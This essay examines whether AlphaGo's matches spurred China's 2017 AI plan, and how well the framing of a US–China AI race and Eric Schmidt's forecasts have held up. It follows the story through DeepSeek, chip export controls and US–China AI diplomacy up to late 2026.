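The plan was complete 42 days after the last game in Wuzhen. That is very little time for several hundred experts, three institutions and the Standing Committee to produce a thirteen-year strategy, and they had started long before the match. Lorand Laskai, in *Beijing's AI Strategy*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, calls the plan "much-anticipated". The match could have helped with the final approval or made some funding easier to get, but it did not cause the plan.

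### Planning as usual

Some analysts doubt that any single shock explains China's 2017 AI plan. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) is the commentary that accompanied the DigiChina translation of the plan. In his part, Rogier Creemers, a scholar of Chinese law and technology policy, compares Chinese policymaking to a pyramid of champagne glasses. The party first decides on the main problem of the period, which in 2017 was the gap between what people needed and what the economy could produce. Smaller problems then spill down from it, and officials write plans to solve each one. China had looked to science and technology for help since Deng Xiaoping's day, so a plan for AI was a natural next step.

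Creemers also rejects Metz's later comparison of the plan to the Apollo programme, which had one clear aim, to put someone on the Moon and bring them back. The Chinese plan covered health care, traffic, pensions, factories, courts, policing and defence. Creemers likens it to a list for Santa and says some phrases were included only to soothe rival ministries. He still takes the plan seriously, because officials had committed political capital to it and would commit money too.

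In the same commentary, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster say that the science ministry, which had been losing influence, gained from the plan, which put a new AI office inside it. Ding notices that the 2017 plan leaves out the other three agencies behind the 2016 programme, which looks like one ministry claiming AI for itself. In *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, Triolo and Goodrich (2018) say that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set its targets. Ding thinks the plan mostly made official what companies and local governments were already doing.

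All this explains why China would eventually have had an AI plan and why the plan took the form it did, but not why the leadership decided on one in the summer of 2016. Even a state that routinely makes plans can be alarmed into acting, and AlphaGo's match in Seoul is a much more likely cause of that alarm than the one in Wuzhen.

### Seoul and Wuzhen

The dates are consistent with Lee Sedol's defeat having raised AI's standing in Chinese policy. The academicians made their proposal four months after the defeat. According to Ding, AI was not among the fifteen scientific megaprojects the government announced that July, but was added as the sixteenth seven months later.

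Chinese experts and officials also responded to the match at the time. The policy proposal *关于发展我国人工智能技术与产业的建议* (2016) ("Suggestions on developing China's AI technology and industry"), which a Chinese science journal published that spring, begins with AlphaGo's four-to-one victory. In April 2016 military thinkers held a workshop on what the games meant for command and decision-making in war. Ding, who describes the workshop, also reports that Baidu searches for "artificial intelligence" had their biggest rise of the year just after AlphaGo won. Together with the two professors' testimony, this is decent evidence that the match made it easier to persuade politicians to support an AI programme.

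It is weaker evidence that there would have been no programme otherwise. Pan was already promoting one, and at the end of the year he set out his case in an academic article, *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016). He cites AlphaGo as one example among many, alongside IBM's medical software, Baidu's translation system and Google's purchase of DNNresearch, which he says caused an uproar. His main argument is that the internet, cheap sensors and huge amounts of data had changed what AI could do, and that China's cities and factories needed it. Ding suggests another foreign influence, the reports on AI policy that the Obama administration began publishing in October 2016. Some analysts saw similarities between them and the Chinese plan.

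AlphaGo's victory in Seoul probably sped up work that had already begun and helped move AI from a line in an internet policy to a national strategy of its own. Without records of what the leaders discussed, it is hard to say how much the victory sped up the work.

Jianlun Qian, a Go teacher in Wuzhen, had feared for the game's future after Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo. In MIT Technology Review's *China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future*, he says that by the time AlphaGo came to Wuzhen, he no longer cared about the results and was thinking about how AI could help his pupils.

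The broadcast ban made a second national shock even less likely. About 280 million people in China had watched a Korean lose to AlphaGo, but the authorities stopped the public from watching a Chinese player lose to it. People could still read the result in the news, but the blackout makes the match an odd parallel to Sputnik, whose signal Americans could hear on the radio in 1957.

The usual explanation for the ban is national pride. Ding offers it with a "perhaps", and de Seta, who thinks it likely, cites Ding, so the two authors share a single guess. It is a reasonable one, because AlphaGo had already beaten Ke Jie in fast online games that January and officials could expect him to lose again. But pride alone doesn't explain why reporters avoided the name Google. The company had defied Chinese censorship in 2010, and a live broadcast would have given it days of free advertising just as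 it was trying to return. Officials could easily have had both motives.

Neither motive reveals much about what the government thought of AI. Some officials had helped to organise the match and sat in the hall, while others shut off the cameras. The people drafting the AI plan had already been working for months, and no evidence connects them with the decision to shut off the cameras. The authorities also seem to have cared more about the live event than about keeping Google out of the news for good. China Daily published a summary of Metz's article a week after the last game, with Google in the headline.

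## How the book presents a race between the United States and China, and how that has held up

After the auction at Lake Tahoe, Kai Yu of Baidu flew to Beijing next to Li Deng, another Chinese-born researcher, who had taken part for Microsoft. They were old acquaintances, but they weren't sure which companies had bid and couldn't reveal their own employers' parts. Metz describes them standing at the back of the cabin for hours, discussing deep learning while each tried to work out what the other knew. He writes that both understood the auction had been "like a starting gun", and he calls it "the beginning of a global arms race".

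That arms race is between companies. Metz lists the four bidders, followed by Facebook and OpenAI. Baidu is the only Chinese company among them, and it enters the race as a search company that wants better engineers. The two men on the plane would also be hard to assign to national teams, since one of them worked for Microsoft.

The publisher's description of the book follows the same order. It describes an arms race spanning Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI, and then adds: "But some believed that China would beat them all to the finish line." The description doesn't identify who believed this. It also puts a country into a race against companies, and the finish line implies that only one of them can win, whereas Google and Facebook could both hire good researchers and make money from them.

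Metz uses the Wuzhen match and a talk that Eric Schmidt gave in Washington six months later to move from a race between companies to one between countries. *China Gains on the U.S. in the Artificial Intelligence Arms Race* (2017), a New York Times article about weapons, had already framed AI as a race between countries in its headline that February, three months before AlphaGo played Ke Jie in Wuzhen.

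Metz was usually careful about attribution in his newspaper work. In *As China marches forward on artificial intelligence, US is silent* (Metz, 2018), he wrote that American technologists saw China's 2017 plan as "a direct challenge". He attributed the prediction that China might become the most powerful AI country in the world to Kai-Fu Lee, who ran a Chinese venture capital firm devoted to AI. But Metz wrote in his own voice that America's long lead had "started to dwindle", and that much critical research was already moving to places like Toronto, London and Beijing. Two of those three cities are in countries allied with the United States, so the movement of research to them is poor evidence that China was gaining.

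### What Schmidt predicted in Washington

Schmidt chaired both Alphabet, Google's parent company, and the Defense Innovation Advisory Board, which advised the Pentagon on technology. In November 2017 he spoke at a conference on AI and security held by the think tank CNAS. In *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address*, Schmidt (2017) summarized China's plan as catching up by 2020, being "better than us" by 2025 and dominating the industry by 2030.

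The headline of Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) presented Schmidt's summary of the Chinese government's targets as his own prediction. The summary was also rather loose, because the plan's goal for 2025 was for only some Chinese technologies to lead the world. When an audience member asked for his own forecast, Schmidt said he assumed that the American lead would last five more years while China caught up "extremely quickly". He said the two countries might "possibly" be level by then, but he found it hard to see how China could be ahead.

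Schmidt also resisted the phrase "arms race". When a State Department official asked about limits to prevent one, he said that Chinese progress did not necessarily mean an arms race and that it depended on how things were done. Yet he wanted the United States to react as it had to Sputnik, with a national strategy and more money for basic research, and he said he didn't care whether fear or leadership brought this about. He also wanted easier immigration for scientists, including Iranians, who he hoped would work for Google.

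These policies made sense on almost any view of China, and several would have helped Alphabet. Fortune (2020) was blunter, reporting that Schmidt and some politicians appeared to be "stoking fears about China's dominance" to make AI funding seem urgent. It also noted Schmidt's huge holding in Alphabet.

He also described Baidu differently. In Wuzhen he had told the company it would be better off using Google's software. Six months later, in Washington, he named it as one of the three companies leading the field, alongside Google and Facebook. Nothing had happened to Baidu in between to explain the change, but he was now asking Americans to spend money.

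### The case for calling it a race

Race framing describes AI development as a contest between countries that one of them will win. Schmidt became its best-connected advocate, despite his doubts about the term "arms race". He and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison wrote the Belfer Center paper that traced China's AI effort to Xi Jinping's reaction to a game of Go. Schmidt also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. The commission published its final report on 1 March 2021, two weeks before *Genius Makers* came out.

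The commission argued that the same advances in AI can improve factories, surveillance, cyberattacks and weapons, so a country that falls well behind becomes vulnerable in all of them at once. China had declared its intention to lead, and the commissioners thought it had the talent and resources to overtake the United States within a decade. They concluded that Washington should organise itself to win. The argument is hard to dismiss because it doesn't depend on the two countries wanting the same thing from AI, since China could be interested mainly in better factories and still end up with better weapons.

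Some of the evidence people offered at the time was weaker than the argument it supported. In December 2017 a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations called China's ambitions the first credible threat to American technological supremacy since the Soviet Union. Its main example was Baidu, which had built a speech recognition system that outperformed humans a year before any Western firm did. Andrew Ng's laboratory in California almost certainly built that system.

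In *AI Superpowers*, Lee made the economic argument that the great discovery, deep learning, was already behind us and that the profits would go to whoever applied it best. For that, a country needed huge amounts of data and many competent engineers more than it needed a few geniuses. People in China were paying for meals, taxis and bicycles by phone, and every payment left a record that a neural network could learn from. Qi Lu gave much the same reason for joining Baidu. The Texas congressman Will Hurd was harsher in the Fortune report, saying that the Chinese collected data without caring about civil liberties.

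### The case against

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, describe the dangers of this language in a 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They argue that talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes AI look like a matter of national security and leaves less room to discuss how to use it well. If governments believe the talk, they may start a real race, in which developers skip safety work for fear of coming second. Someone might also win and gain dangerous power over everyone else, or a rival might attack to prevent that.

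Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh don't deny that countries compete, but they argue that leaders have some choice about how to present the technology, and that this choice affects what other governments do. That seems right, though it is hard to say how large the effect is. The United States can't end Chinese competition by describing it more politely, and China was drafting its plan in 2016, before most of the American rhetoric.

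Jeffrey Ding's objections are more practical. In his 2018 study of the Chinese plan, he scored China's overall AI potential at about half of America's and put China ahead only in access to data. Even that lead is easy to overrate, since data isn't interchangeable. Records of lunch purchases in Hangzhou can help a company sell lunches there, but they won't teach a computer to translate Portuguese or read an X-ray.

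Ding later questioned the idea of a finish line. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues from earlier industrial revolutions that the countries that gained most were those that spread a new technology, such as electricity, through their whole economies. Being first to invent it mattered less. Spreading it took decades and depended on large numbers of ordinary engineers. Lee also preferred many engineers to a few geniuses, but he was looking at phone apps, which Chinese consumers took up very quickly. Ding was looking at the rest of the economy, where he found China much slower to adopt new technology than to invent it.

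More recent critics question whether China is pursuing the same goal. Many American companies say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Washington think tank Brookings, compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend in 2026. He writes that the United States would have the decisive advantage if computing power and AGI were all that mattered. But he finds Chinese policymakers more interested in making models efficient, getting people to use them and putting them into physical products.

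An article in American Affairs makes a similar argument, that Beijing certainly wants to lead but has its own measures of success. Under either argument, the two countries are still rivals. Chan had argued only that there was more than one race, and he acknowledges that Alibaba and DeepSeek also talk about AGI. In July 2026, after the release of a powerful Chinese model called Kimi K3, he still described the AI race as "a contest between nations over global power and influence".

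### The forecasts and the record

China did not catch up by 2020, the goal in its plan, or by November 2022, the end of the five years in which Schmidt thought it could. OpenAI released ChatGPT on the last day of that month, when no Chinese company had a comparable public product.

The gap then narrowed quickly. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a little-known company in Hangzhou, released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged it roughly equal to OpenAI's o1, which had introduced this approach in September 2024. DeepSeek had an early version of R1 only a couple of months after o1 appeared, so it caught up much faster than Chinese companies had before.

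What frightened investors was the price. Michigan Public (2025) reported DeepSeek's figures as a little over 2,000 Nvidia chips, a few weeks and $5.6 million, when other developers had reportedly used 10,000 chips or more and spent upwards of $100 million. (The $5.6 million was for the final training run of an earlier model on which DeepSeek built R1. It left out salaries, failed experiments and the cost of buying the chips.)

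Metz covered the panic over DeepSeek for the New York Times. In *What to Know About DeepSeek and How It Is Upending A.I*, he wrote that the company had raised the question of whether American firms "were even competitive in A.I. anymore". He quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who called DeepSeek "AI's Sputnik moment". People had applied the same phrase to a Google program in China eight years earlier. President Trump told Republicans that DeepSeek was a "wakeup call" to be "laser focused on competing to win", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

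As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best models that anyone can download and run are Chinese, and they are some months behind. That is a small lag for a country that had no rival to ChatGPT when it appeared. The prediction that China would be "better than us" by 2025 was wrong, but Schmidt's remark that it would catch up extremely quickly looks right, if a few years early.

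Which country is ahead also depends on what one counts. A Brookings podcast in June 2026 opened with a recording of Trump saying that "we are leading China by a lot". The next month the news agency AP (2026) reported that Chinese models were gaining users in the United States because they were cheap, open and good enough. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models and over 180,000 new models that other developers have built from them. Downloads overstate use, since one developer may download a model many times, but they suggest that a country can trail in building the most advanced models and still lead in supplying models for others to use.

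DeepSeek's success counts against Lee's theory about data. The company grew out of a hedge fund and had no shopping or payment app to supply data. Language models learn largely from text on the public internet, much of it in English, which American companies could collect just as easily. Lee's view of engineers has held up better, since good engineering was a large part of why DeepSeek got so much out of limited equipment.

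### Baidu's place today

In March 2023, Baidu became the first of China's big internet companies to answer ChatGPT, with a chatbot called Ernie. *DeepSeek*, an article on the University of Technology Sydney's website, reports that users mocked it. Tencent and ByteDance followed with chatbots that critics dismissed as inferior copies of ChatGPT. But ByteDance's Doubao later passed 100 million daily users, according to the Asia Society article. People discussing the leading Chinese models now usually mean those of DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance or Moonshot, the maker of Kimi.

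Baidu is still a large AI company. Apollo, the self-driving project that Lu promoted, led to one of the world's biggest robotaxi services. In language models, though, Baidu has lost the position it held when Metz was reporting. Its early start in deep learning did not protect that position when the technology changed. Of the three companies Schmidt called leaders in 2017, only Google still makes some of the strongest models. Metz's list of competitors has held up better because it included OpenAI.

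### Chips

The scarce resource in AI was people in 2012 and chips ten years later. In October 2022 the Biden administration stopped the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China, arguing that they could strengthen the Chinese military. Nvidia designed slower versions that it could still sell there, including the H800 that DeepSeek used, until Washington banned those too.

Metz doesn't seem to have anticipated this. His excerpt in Wired is about researchers and money, and his 2018 article on the Chinese plan discusses government funding, immigration and the size of China's market. He had noticed Google's AI chips in Wuzhen, but he saw them as something Google hoped to rent to Chinese customers.

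There were already signs that China was weak in chips. Its own plan admitted a lack of high-end chips, and CNAS (2019) described a Politburo study session in October 2018 at which Xi called for China to reduce its dependence on foreign suppliers of key technologies. Schmidt overlooked this weakness in Washington, where he doubted that export limits would work because "there isn't a fissile material that you can sort of constrain". By March 2021 his own commission had found a close equivalent in chipmaking. It urged the government to keep China two generations behind in that field and to work with the Netherlands and Japan to deny it the necessary machines.

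How well the controls have worked is still in dispute. They can still hold DeepSeek back even if they made it more efficient, as the Carnegie Endowment thought they probably had. The company still can't buy enough chips, and Chan's spending figures suggest that the shortage matters more as models grow.

China also gets around the controls through smuggling and remote rental. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a Fortune opinion piece reprinted by ChinaTechNews that argues for tighter rules, gives figures for both. The research group Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's AI computing power. The Institute for Progress, another research group, calculates that Chinese companies get a quarter of their computing power by renting it remotely.

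Washington has loosened its rules on chip exports and then tightened them again. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its advanced H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers, with the government taking 25 per cent of the revenue. Officials have since approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for companies including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, all of which are on the Pentagon's list of firms tied to the Chinese military. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to ship top chips to foreign data centres that serve large Chinese clients. The government's willingness to allow sales to China suggests that it is not certain it is in a race to the finish.

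### Race language in government

The White House called its AI plan of 23 July 2025 *Winning the Race*. The plan compared the contest to the space race and said that the United States and its allies had to win. It proposed lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres, exports of American AI systems to friendly countries and stricter enforcement of the chip controls.

Three days later, at a conference in Shanghai, China published a *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which called for international cooperation and help for poorer countries. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. Comparing the two plans makes China look somewhat better than it should, because its plan was for foreigners and the American one was mostly about domestic policy. China had not withdrawn its goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Its domestic "AI Plus" policy, issued that August,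 fits Chan's account better than either plan, since its main targets were for how widely people and businesses would use AI.

The two governments have started to talk to each other about the risks. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the American one says "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one says "AI". (Trump dislikes the older term.)

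Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Schmidt had said in his 2017 talk that a similar rule for the use of force was obvious.

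Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared that talk of a race would crowd out cooperation. Some cooperation has survived so far, but rivals can cooperate even during a real arms race. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and went on building missiles. Michelle Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that the leaders had left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the newest American chip curbs to be among the first tests of the détente.
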